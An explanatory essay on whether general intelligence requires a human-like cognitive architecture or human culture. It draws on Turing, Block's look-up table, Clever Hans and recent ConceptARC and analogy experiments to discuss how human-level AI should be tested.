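# Does general intelligence need a human-like mind or human culture, and how should human-level AI be tested?

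## What does it mean for intelligence to be general but not human-like?

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of cognitive task, including new ones. Definitions differ on how many tasks a system has to manage and whose tasks count. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general intelligence, which researchers usually judge against human performance. The current debate centres on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers usually train further to answer questions, reason and use tools.

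Human beings are the only case of general intelligence that almost everybody accepts, which makes it hard to tell which human features general intelligence requires. People also have two hands, a native language, an unreliable memory, and the stories and customs they grew up with. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes the field as working "from a sample of one" and proposes counting a feature as a requirement only if a system without it would fail across some substantial class of tasks. Some researchers hold that a machine could be generally intelligent without a mind organised like a human's and without any knowledge of human culture. Others reply that it needs one or both, or that "general" has no meaning apart from humans.

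### The alien on the radio

Suppose astronomers make radio contact with a being on a distant planet. Over several years it proves theorems that mathematicians send it, finds the weak joint in a bridge design, works out the rules of a card game from a few recorded hands, and gives useful advice on a water dispute between two towns. It does well on new problems in every field that anyone tries. Yet it has never heard of Shakespeare, and it has no separate short-term memory. A person holds a few items in mind for some seconds, as when dialling a telephone number, and then loses most of them, whereas the alien has a single memory that keeps everything it takes in.

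Writers in this debate often use aliens as examples of intelligence that isn't human-like. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited Comment in *Nature*, used a disembodied alien communicating by radio to argue that intelligence does not require a body. A reader quotes the passage under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. In a 2023 remark that opens The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski said ChatGPT seemed to him like a space alien that had suddenly appeared and could talk with people, and he asked what kind of intelligence it had if not a human one.

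The alien on the radio is human-level because it performs as well as people do, but it is not human-like because it doesn't work the way people do. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) calls the two properties "logically independent", so a system can also be human-like without being human-level. A program that copied human memory stage by stage, including forgetting, would be human-like in that respect but might still be very bad at designing bridges. *Don't Be a Crabby Patty About AI* (Chopra, 2014) separates the engineering aim of artificial intelligence, which is to build machines for tasks that take intelligence in people, from the scientific aim of understanding and replicating human thought. "Human-like" describes the scientific aim, while "human-level" describes the engineering aim, which gives no reason to care how the alien remembers things.

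A system's cognitive architecture is the lasting organisation of its mind: its memories, its attention, its ways of learning and how they interact. Cognitive scientists have worked for about four decades on computer models of such organisation, including Soar and ACT-R. Machine-learning researchers use "architecture" differently. The "transformer architecture" behind today's LLMs is the layout of a neural network, roughly which calculations feed into which. The two kinds of architecture can vary separately. Subasioglu and Subasioglu mention CoALA, a framework that organises agents built on language models around modular memory, a structured set of actions and a decision cycle. An engineer could run the same transformer both within that framework and as a bare chatbot, giving two cognitive architectures on one network architecture. So even if transformers are wired nothing like brains, that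 does not settle whether a system built from one has a human-like mind.

Cultural knowledge is what people know because they belong to a society, such as its history, customs, stories, celebrities, jokes and unstated conventions. Knowledge of Shakespeare is an example. Cultural learning is the ability to acquire any kind of knowledge or skill from others. The alien lacks human cultural knowledge but very probably has cultural learning, since a being with a radio transmitter has presumably not worked out all of physics by itself. Joseph Henrich, in Bakshi's summary, argues that the distinguishing feature of human intelligence is accurate social learning, through which knowledge builds up over generations. If he is right, that is a reason to think cultural learning is important, but not a reason to require knowledge of Shakespeare.

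### Three senses of "need"

People who say that general intelligence needs culture or a human-like architecture can mean at least three things. They may mean that, by definition, nothing without that feature would count as intelligent, whatever it did. They may mean that, in practice, nobody could build a generally intelligent system without it. Or they may mean that we would lack the evidence to tell whether a system without it was intelligent.

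General intelligence might need a human-like architecture or human culture in practice, by definition, or as evidence that the intelligence is there. Something can be needed in one of these senses but not another. Early aeroplanes needed propellers in practice, but nobody thought propellers were part of what flying means. A traveller needs a passport as evidence of who she is, but she is the same person without it. Each of the three senses applies to both architecture and culture, so there are six questions.

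| Sense of "need" | Human-like architecture | Human culture |
|---|---|---|
| By definition | Does the alien fail to count as intelligent because its memory is not organised like a person's? | Does it fail to count because it does not know what people know? |
| In practice | Could anything solve so wide a range of problems without a memory like a person's? | Could anything get so far without human knowledge, or without others to learn from? |
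| As evidence | Are good answers a reliable sign of intelligence when they come from a mind so unlike a human one? | Could people recognise intelligence in a being with which they share no stories or conventions? |

A yes in the top row trivially implies a yes in the second, because nothing could then be generally intelligent without the feature. The reverse does not hold, because showing that every workable system ends up with a short-term store would not change the definition of general intelligence.

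Much of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that whoever learns a language takes in abstractions that earlier generations worked out, and that a powerful enough learning system, biological or artificial, can recover much of the structure of the world from them. On the practical question about culture, this suggests that LLMs owe much of their ability to human culture, but it leaves open whether a system with a different history could do without it. University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing a machine with a lone person leaves out most of it. That may well be true of humans, but concluding that the alien's intelligence must also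 have these features requires a further premise, which will be different for each row of the table.

In the discussion at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin is concerned mostly with evidence. He thinks it is rational to consider whether an answer came from an unaided human brain or from a product of engineers, and he would more readily credit an evolved alien than a present-day computer that behaved the same way. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object on practical grounds that performance-based definitions give engineers no guidance on what to build. They instead define "True Intelligence" by its internal organisation. They openly stipulate this definition, which is fair, but doing so doesn't show that a system organised differently would be less capable.

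### From Turing to 2026

The idea that a machine might think in its own way dates to the beginnings of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He then raised an objection to the game that he called "a very strong one". A machine might fail because its thinking is "very different from what a man does", just as a man pretending to be a machine would immediately give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing answered that the objection need not trouble us if somebody nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game well.

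On this answer, success in the game is evidence of thinking, but failure is not evidence against it. One of Turing's sample questions asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland. The alien would have to ask what a sonnet is, and the interrogator would then know it wasn't human. By Turing's own reasoning, this would not show that the alien cannot think.

Turing also gave little weight to material similarities between computers and nervous systems. Others thought it important that both use electricity, but he pointed out that Charles Babbage had designed a wholly mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. He wrote that anyone looking for similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

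Later definitions dropped the reference to imitation. In 2007, Legg and Hutter formally defined intelligence as performance across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that task scores measure skill, which a developer can raise with enough training data, and that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues reported that OpenAI's LLM GPT-4 could solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and showed "sparks" of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which recounts the last two steps, adds that AI researchers argued over general intelligence largely without consulting the psychologists who had been measuring it in people and had their own definition.

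### The case that general intelligence is already here

In a *Nature* Comment of February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen went further than "sparks" and concluded that current LLMs already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They started from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and specified it in terms of breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them). They set no exact threshold. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes them as working out the concept from cases "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". Humans clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly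 lacks it, however good it is at arithmetic.

Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, lists four things that, in the four researchers' view, general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection. Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism, and human memory is often false.
- Universality. No individual can do every cognitive task, and an octopus controls eight arms independently, which no human can.
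- Likeness to humans. The human brain is one form of cognitive architecture among possible others.
- Superintelligence. A system can be generally intelligent without surpassing human abilities.

Johnson's list does not include culture. The claim about culture comes from a sentence in the Comment, quoted by Feser (2026) in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, which says that generally intelligent systems "need not replicate human cognitive architecture or understand human cultural references". The sentence before it credits Turing with the point that different substrates can realise intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. But the claim that intelligence can be made of different materials is separate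 from the claim that it can have a different architecture. A silicon copy of a human mind, including its short-term memory, would establish the first claim but provide no evidence for the second. The phrase "cultural references" is also narrow, since it covers Shakespeare but does not obviously cover cultural learning.

The four researchers sorted the evidence for their conclusion into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first, which they call the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever achieve. In early 2026 they judged that leading LLMs had met the first two. In their view, no single test is decisive, and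 the evidence accumulates as it does when we judge other people's intelligence without looking inside their heads.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, and Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, reject that parallel with people because of how LLMs produce their answers. Daniel Story, at Daily Nous, considers the opening definition human-centred. Feser's objection applies directly to the alien example. He accepts that intelligence need not look as it does in humans, but observes that someone could use the same argument to defend the claim that a stone is intelligent. A list of what intelligence does not require must therefore come with an account of what it does require. The Comment's criteria of breadth and depth do rule out the stone, but Feser thinks they are too loose to separate intelligence from a good imitation.

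Will Conner, also at Daily Nous, suspects a slide from "intelligent" to "generally intelligent", since people may well call a voice on the radio intelligent without thinking it competent in everything. This objection does not apply to the alien described above, but only because the story gives it that competence from the start. The Comment also accuses critics who say that intelligence needs a body of anthropocentric bias, which means treating a feature of human minds as a requirement for intelligence with no reason except that humans have it. Conner replies that these critics do have an independent reason, namely that a general intelligence must respond to feedback from its surroundings. That reason is open to dispute, but it does not depend on humans having bodies, and anyone who would require the alien to have short-term memory or culture needs a similarly independent reason.

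*Turing cycles* (2026), a more sceptical blog post about the Comment, rejects the question. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. The four researchers knew of the still stronger view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

### Why the choice of test depends on the answer

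Suppose the astronomers want to test the alien. In an imitation game, a question about something as ordinary as school dinners would reveal that it wasn't human. An examiner using a battery modelled on human intelligence tests might ask it to repeat a string of digits, which measures short-term memory in people. The alien would repeat a million of them, and it is hard to say what that score would mean. Puzzles intended to be free of culture might suit it well, and so might a formal measure in the style of Legg and Hutter. Its results on tests of paid work would depend largely on the job, since it could be excellent at structural engineering but very bad at planning weddings.

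An examiner who picks one of these tests takes a position on some of the six questions. If general intelligence includes knowledge of human culture, the wedding is a fair test and the alien has failed it. If culture matters only as evidence, because examiners cannot follow a mind that shares none of their conventions, the alien may have failed because the examiner didn't understand it, and it could pass with a better translator.

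High and low scores are also both hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that odd errors do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence, and that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not show wide ability. Subasioglu and Subasioglu raise a similar concern about the three tiers, that evidence from many tests is only as good as the construct validity of each, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The alien shows how this could go wrong at the first tier. Given a dictionary and some time, it would pass if the tier required only literacy and adequate conversation, but it would fail if the tier required passing for a person, even though it easily meets the expert tier.

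## Does it matter how a machine arrives at the right answer?

All the tests that the astronomers might give the alien are based on its answers. An examiner could also investigate how the alien reaches them, but it isn't obvious that she should care. If the bridge stands up and the two towns accept the division of the water, the alien's methods might not seem to matter.

Functionalism gives one reason not to care about at least some details of how a machine works, because it defines a mental state by its causes and effects. The philosopher Ned Block uses pain as an example. Damage to the body tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and an effort to move the damaged part away from the source of the damage. This description doesn't mention nerve cells, so anything with a state that plays the same role could be in pain.

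Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state. Hilary Putnam, who did much to establish functionalism in the 1960s, used the octopus as an example. If pain were a certain physical state of a mammal's brain, an octopus could feel pain only if its very different nervous system could enter that same state, which Putnam thought unlikely. Jerry Fodor made the same point about money. Coins, cheques and strings of shells have little in common physically, yet economists can state general truths about payments. Block and Fodor had pointed out that each particular pain may be a physical event in some body even if pain in general is not one kind of physical event.

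Under functionalism, the examiner can ignore what the alien is made of, but not everything that goes on inside it, because a mental state is defined partly by its effects on other mental states. Behaviourism, an older and stronger doctrine, holds that only outward behaviour counts. Functionalism alone therefore doesn't support Chen and colleagues' advice to judge LLMs without looking inside them.

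### Flying without flapping

Engineers often use aircraft to argue that a machine doesn't have to work the way a living thing does to get the same result. A gull flaps its wings and an airliner doesn't, but both fly. Flight also evolved more than once, and Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use this to explain how a machine could do what people do, but by unfamiliar means. They add that different means lead to different results when conditions change. An airliner, for example, can cross an ocean overnight but can't perch on a chimney as a gull can.

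The comparison between intelligence and flight supports less than it seems to, because even with flight, some ways of producing the right appearance don't count. A crane can hold a piano in the air indefinitely, but the piano isn't flying. We can explain why because we understand lift. Anyone who compares intelligence to flight still has to say which ways of producing right answers don't count as intelligence, and there is no agreed theory of intelligence to base that on.

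### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that he thought was clearly like the crane. He used it to argue against defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He had made this definition as strong as he could. He called it a capacity because an intelligent being might be paralysed or might prefer to play dumb, and he granted for the sake of argument that someone could give a definition of "sensible" that wasn't circular.

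To build Block's machine, a very large team of programmers lists every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which at least one side talks sense, and records the list on tape. The list is finite because the number of words and the typing time are both limited. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To make the replies sound like one person's, the programmers might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

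This machine would converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". It makes a clever pun only because a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the tape. Block compares it with a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, repeating each one's moves in his game against the other, so that in effect they are playing each other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but once we know how he chose them, we can't judge his ability at chess from them. We already describe much ordinary behaviour by its source. Block observes elsewhere that the same movements may be throwing or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause.

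Nobody will ever build the machine, because there are too many possible strings of words to store. Suppose the language has only 10,000 words, and consider strings of 100 words, which take less than a minute to say. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible strings. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so storing one string per atom would take 10^320 universes. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^100 made sense, 10^300 would remain.

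Block estimated the number of possible hour-long conversations. He started from an old estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, arbitrarily assumed that 10^15 of them are meaningful, and allowed 100 sentences per hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He also described a smaller version of the machine that stores a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each possible remark. On the same assumptions, the interrogator contributes fifty of the sentences, so the tree still has about 10^750 branches.

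This arithmetic doesn't rescue the definition, because a definition has to hold for every possible case, including cases that physics rules out. Block says we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even without a theory of life. In the same way, if a possible machine could give sensible replies to everything and still not be intelligent, then intelligence cannot simply be the capacity to give sensible replies.

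The size of the table does matter when an examiner has to judge whether an hour of sensible conversation is evidence of intelligence. A complete table of possible conversations could not fit into the universe, so the system cannot be retrieving whole conversations from one. Block's example therefore shows that good conversation does not define intelligence, but it can still be evidence of it.

Some defenders of behavioural tests have tried to exclude the table by amending the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. On that basis, one could define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies without an explosion of stored or searched possibilities. Block replies that this definition mentions what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it already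 concedes that inner processing matters. He adds that it would still admit other doubtful cases, such as a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Many people would hesitate to agree with him about the particle computer, because it reacts to new situations and doesn't rely on replies prepared beforehand, which were what made the table easy to judge.

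Block accepts that an intelligent system may think differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists on both planets then discover that the two species process information quite differently. Denying that the Martians are intelligent on those grounds would, he says, be "crude human chauvinism". He claims only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour, however good the behaviour looks. He suspects that the table lacks a certain "richness", perhaps to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits he can't say much more about it. The alien on the radio easily meets this standard, since it solves problems that nobody had solved for it.

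### Two arguments from 2026

At Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin used the look-up table to object to the definition that Chen and colleagues start from. A large enough table, he wrote, could handle any task that a person does at a keyboard, but only the people who programmed it would be intelligent. He argued that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only as part of a larger body of evidence. When we call other people intelligent, we infer that they do something similar to what we do, and knowing that they have ordinary human brains supports the inference. He compared this with shopping for fruit, where a quick look is usually enough to tell whether something grew on a plant, unless he knows that many people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit.

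This is hard to fault as a point about evidence, because developers train LLMs on enormous amounts of human writing, and one would expect LLMs to sound like intelligent people whether or not they are intelligent. But the fruit analogy leaves open what sort of property intelligence is. It could be like having grown on a tree, which depends on an apple's history, so that even a perfect copy from a factory would not have the property. Or it could be like being nourishing, which depends on what the apple contains now, and which a chemist can test without knowing where the apple came from. If intelligence is more like being nourishing, the origin of LLMs is a reason to test them more rigorously, but it matters less as the tests improve.

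Another commenter asked Maudlin whether good enough performance alone could ever convince him that a system was intelligent. He said no, because of the look-up table, and added that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table shows that a system could give good answers without intelligence. To put LLMs in the same class, Maudlin would have to show that they do something relevantly similar to looking up answers.

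Vannacci objects that Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of people and LLMs as if both were black boxes, when only people really are. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction (a token is a word or a piece of one). He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, without appealing to understanding or intelligence. In his view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone".

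No machine could meet this condition if we took it literally, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. Yet Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence isn't impossible in principle. The condition would also imply that if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of nerve cells, nobody had ever been intelligent. We would not accept that conclusion. Vannacci can reply that we formed the concept of intelligence from the human case, so people count as intelligent whatever their mechanism turns out to be. But that reply gives no reason to think that explaining a machine's behaviour shows that it isn't intelligent.

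"Token prediction" also explains too little. It describes what developers train a model to do and what form its output takes. Block's table and a person typing also produce one word after another, so we can't use it to determine which of the three is intelligent. For that we need to know how each one selects the next word, and Vannacci himself accepts that the complexity inside LLMs makes their steps difficult to retrace.

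His argument is more promising as a prediction. If statistical patterns in text fully explain an LLM's successes, it should do well where those patterns point to the right answer and badly where they don't, even when a person would find the two problems equally easy. Neither he nor Maudlin, who allows for intelligence in an evolved alien, shows that the mechanism of intelligence has to be human. But their arguments do give a reason to look for tests on which different mechanisms would produce different answers.

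### Clever Hans

Psychologists have been designing such tests for more than a century, because they can't ask animals or babies how they do things. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends that AI researchers adopt psychologists' methods in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Her first example is Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous in 1904 for tapping out answers with his hoof. He could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. People suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could perform without the trainer there, and an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine.

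The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small changes of expression and stopped tapping when he saw them. Questioners made these changes involuntarily, and Hans could detect them even when Pfungst tried to keep his own face still.

Pfungst's trials were control experiments. Hans could have been getting the right answers by calculating or by reading faces, so Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer, which would matter only if Hans was reading faces. More questions of the original kind, however hard, would not have separated the two explanations, because Hans would have kept getting them right. The trials also showed that Hans, though he wasn't doing arithmetic, had a considerable ability to read strangers'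 faces.

Researchers apply the same suspicion to people. In a 2007 experiment that Mitchell describes, babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Afterward, the babies nearly always reached for the helper, and the experimenters concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced up and down at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the babies preferred the hinderer. The first team's lead author responded with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Chen and colleagues complain that critics ask more of machines than of people. That may be true of everyday conversation, but developmental psychologists would not accept a right answer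 from a baby without controls.

For LLMs, the training data is the counterpart of the questioner's face. An LLM can't contain a table of all conversations, but its training data may include the exact question or similar ones. Mitchell borrows Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for the second case, in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions and answers without having the general ability the question was meant to test.

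### Right grids and unintended rules

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for such gaps with grid puzzles, a format François Chollet introduced in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids whose cells have up to ten colours. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by removing only the top and bottom objects. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. The puzzles draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, basic notions of objects, number and space that some of them think are innate in humans.

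The group used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles built around sixteen concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4. Two years later the gap in accuracy had closed. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models that reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their main comparison, the models received each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and could write and run Python programs. On the first attempt, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people.

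The researchers also asked for the rule in words, and sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule captures the designer's idea, an unintended rule fits all the example pairs but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of the row, and a human participant gave that as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. It fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of which digits the experimenters had used to stand for the colours. With different digits, Claude's rule might have picked another colour, while the participant's rule would still have worked.

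The table gives the results of this comparison. The last four columns are percentages of each solver's correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids (%) | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Missing or unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

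In Mitchell's summary, when the answer was correct, models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The figure for people leaves out the nearly one in five whose rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If they are included, people stated the intended rule no more often than the models did. The figures for the other two kinds of rule are firmer evidence. People clearly relied on an unintended rule in about 3% of their correct answers, compared with 10% to 21% for the models, and many of the unclear cases would have to involve unintended rules to close that gap.

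A second difficulty is that people saw coloured pictures, while the models were given digits. People looking at rows of digits might also start sorting them by size, and as Beger and colleagues acknowledge, no one has tested this. When they gave the models pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2% and the others' to below 7%. Yet all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles, but often then got the size of the grid wrong or misplaced an object. So an examiner who looked only at the grids would overestimate the models when they worked from digits and underestimate them when they worked from pictures.

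The researchers found that a model's stated rule would produce the grid it gave in more than 90% of cases, wrong answers included. That makes the rules informative, though a model could still reach a grid in one way and describe another. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran the models three times on a smaller set of 48 puzzles, only a little over half of the puzzles led to the same class of rule every time.

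An unintended rule may not be a fault. Beger and colleagues say they do not regard such rules as incorrect, only as a mismatch with the abstractions people use. If the complaint is only that Claude doesn't think about the middle of a row as people do, it is a complaint that Claude isn't humanlike, and the same complaint might apply to the alien. The odd rules count against Claude's intelligence if they fail on new cases that the intended rule would handle. Reading the rules can suggest that they will fail, but the direct way to find out is to try more grids.

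Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, did this with newer models. They wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles on the same sixteen concepts, which could not have been in any model's training data, and gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of three. The best of the openly available models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

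Judging by these figures, the model seems often to have found a rule that covers only some cases, or to have found the right rule and applied it unreliably. It would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles if it had either grasped each rule completely or missed it completely, and in about 1% if its errors had fallen at random across all the grids. The results fit neither pattern. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, and because the experimenters compared models only with one another, we don't know how often people would get all ten. They also deliberately left out the large commercial models, which may be more consistent.

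Results from a much smaller network, trained from scratch on the puzzles alone, suggest that one cause is the small number of examples. With three example pairs per puzzle, the network solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so in 58%, more than any of the larger models had achieved with three. More examples rule out more of the accidental patterns. That helps if the goal is a reliable solver, but the format was meant to test the ability to work out a rule from very few examples.

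### Altered alphabets

Earlier experiments changed the problem itself. In a letter-string analogy, the examiner says that abc changes to abd and asks what the same change would do to pqrs. The usual answer is pqrt. In 2023 a team reported that GPT-3, an LLM OpenAI released in 2020, matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Mitchell and Martha Lewis suspected that the model was relying on the familiar alphabet, which appears often in its training data, so they made up new alphabets. Some had a few letters out of order, and others used symbols instead of letters.

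Suppose e and m swap places in the alphabet, so that it begins a, b, c, d, m, f. If abc changes to abd, then bcd should change to bcm. A solver that has understood "replace the last letter with the one after it" only needs to check the new order, while one that relies on having seen the old order will answer bce. Mitchell reports that people did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models that she and Lewis tested did substantially worse.

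That result covers LLMs only up to GPT-4. It is good evidence that those models' scores on the ordinary problems overstated how generally they could draw analogies, but it doesn't show how the systems of 2026 would do on the same test. A model that failed might also have understood the analogy but lost its place in the unfamiliar alphabet, much as o3 found the right rule for a picture and then drew the grid wrongly. An experimenter could check for this by asking the model to name the letter after d in the new alphabet, with no analogy involved.

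### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours. A mind is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with abilities far beyond ours in some areas and surprising failures in others. They build on Susan Schneider, who calls systems with such uneven abilities "savants". She rejects the common view that AI moves along a single scale from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence, and she warns that anyone waiting for AI to behave just like a person first may not notice when something more capable arrives.

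*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes its main example of odd errors from programs that label photographs. Researchers can make such a program mislabel an obvious object by changing the image in ways that no person would notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features that are in the image data but that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore treat the errors as blind spots, similar to optical illusions, rather than as proof that the programs had never learned the concepts, as critics claimed. People keep seeing two equal lines as unequal in one such illusion, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

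The comparison with illusions holds only if a system can find and correct its strange errors, as a person told about an illusion can check it with a ruler and will trust the measurement. Such errors do little harm. If the system can't correct them, they limit what it can achieve, whatever their cause. The number of errors matters too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, so failures across many goals and environments would count against it, though a few odd ones do not. Qwen3.5 failed to complete three-quarters of its puzzles, which is more than a single odd error, but those puzzles cover only a small part of what a general intelligence might have to do.

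They are equally cautious about high scores. An IQ test consists of a few kinds of puzzle, and it tells an examiner about a person's wider abilities only to the extent that, in people, skill at those puzzles goes along with skill at other things. LLMs can score above the human average on such tests, and o3 scored slightly above people on ConceptARC, but an examiner can't assume that they can do everything else a person with the same score could do. For a system as unlike us as the alien, she would have to test the other abilities directly, including many that she would never think of checking in a person.

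## Does general intelligence require a human-like design?

The alien does well in every field with a memory unlike any person's, but it is fictional, so it can't show that anyone could build such a mind. General intelligence might need a human-like design in practice, even if its definition doesn't require one. The strong form of this claim is that engineers have to copy the organisation of the human mind. A weaker form is that any system that becomes generally intelligent will end up organised like a human mind, whatever its engineers planned.

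### The mind as a blueprint

A cognitive architecture specifies which memories a mind has, how information moves between them, what happens in a single step of thought, and what changes when it learns. It leaves out most of what the system knows. In ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, one memory holds facts and another holds if-then rules. If the goal is to add three and four, a rule that matches this goal requests the sum from the fact memory, the memory returns seven, and another rule writes it down. Only one rule can act at a time, each step takes about a twentieth of a second, and facts that the system hasn't used lately take longer to retrieve. These restrictions let researchers compare the program's timing and mistakes with a person's.

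Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, also works by if-then rules. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it treats the choice as a smaller problem, solves that, and saves the solution as a new rule. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, described what such systems had in common. Their Common Model of Cognition has a working memory for the current task, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and components for perception and movement.

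The builders of Soar and ACT-R explicitly set out to replicate aspects of human-level intelligence, as Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) recount in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* One motive was scientific, since a program that behaves like a person helps to test a theory about people. There was also an engineering argument that if nobody knows what intelligence requires, it makes sense to copy the one example that works. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1974 that he drew "no boundary" between a theory of human thinking and a scheme for an intelligent machine, because neither field had theories good enough to explain or produce much mental capacity.

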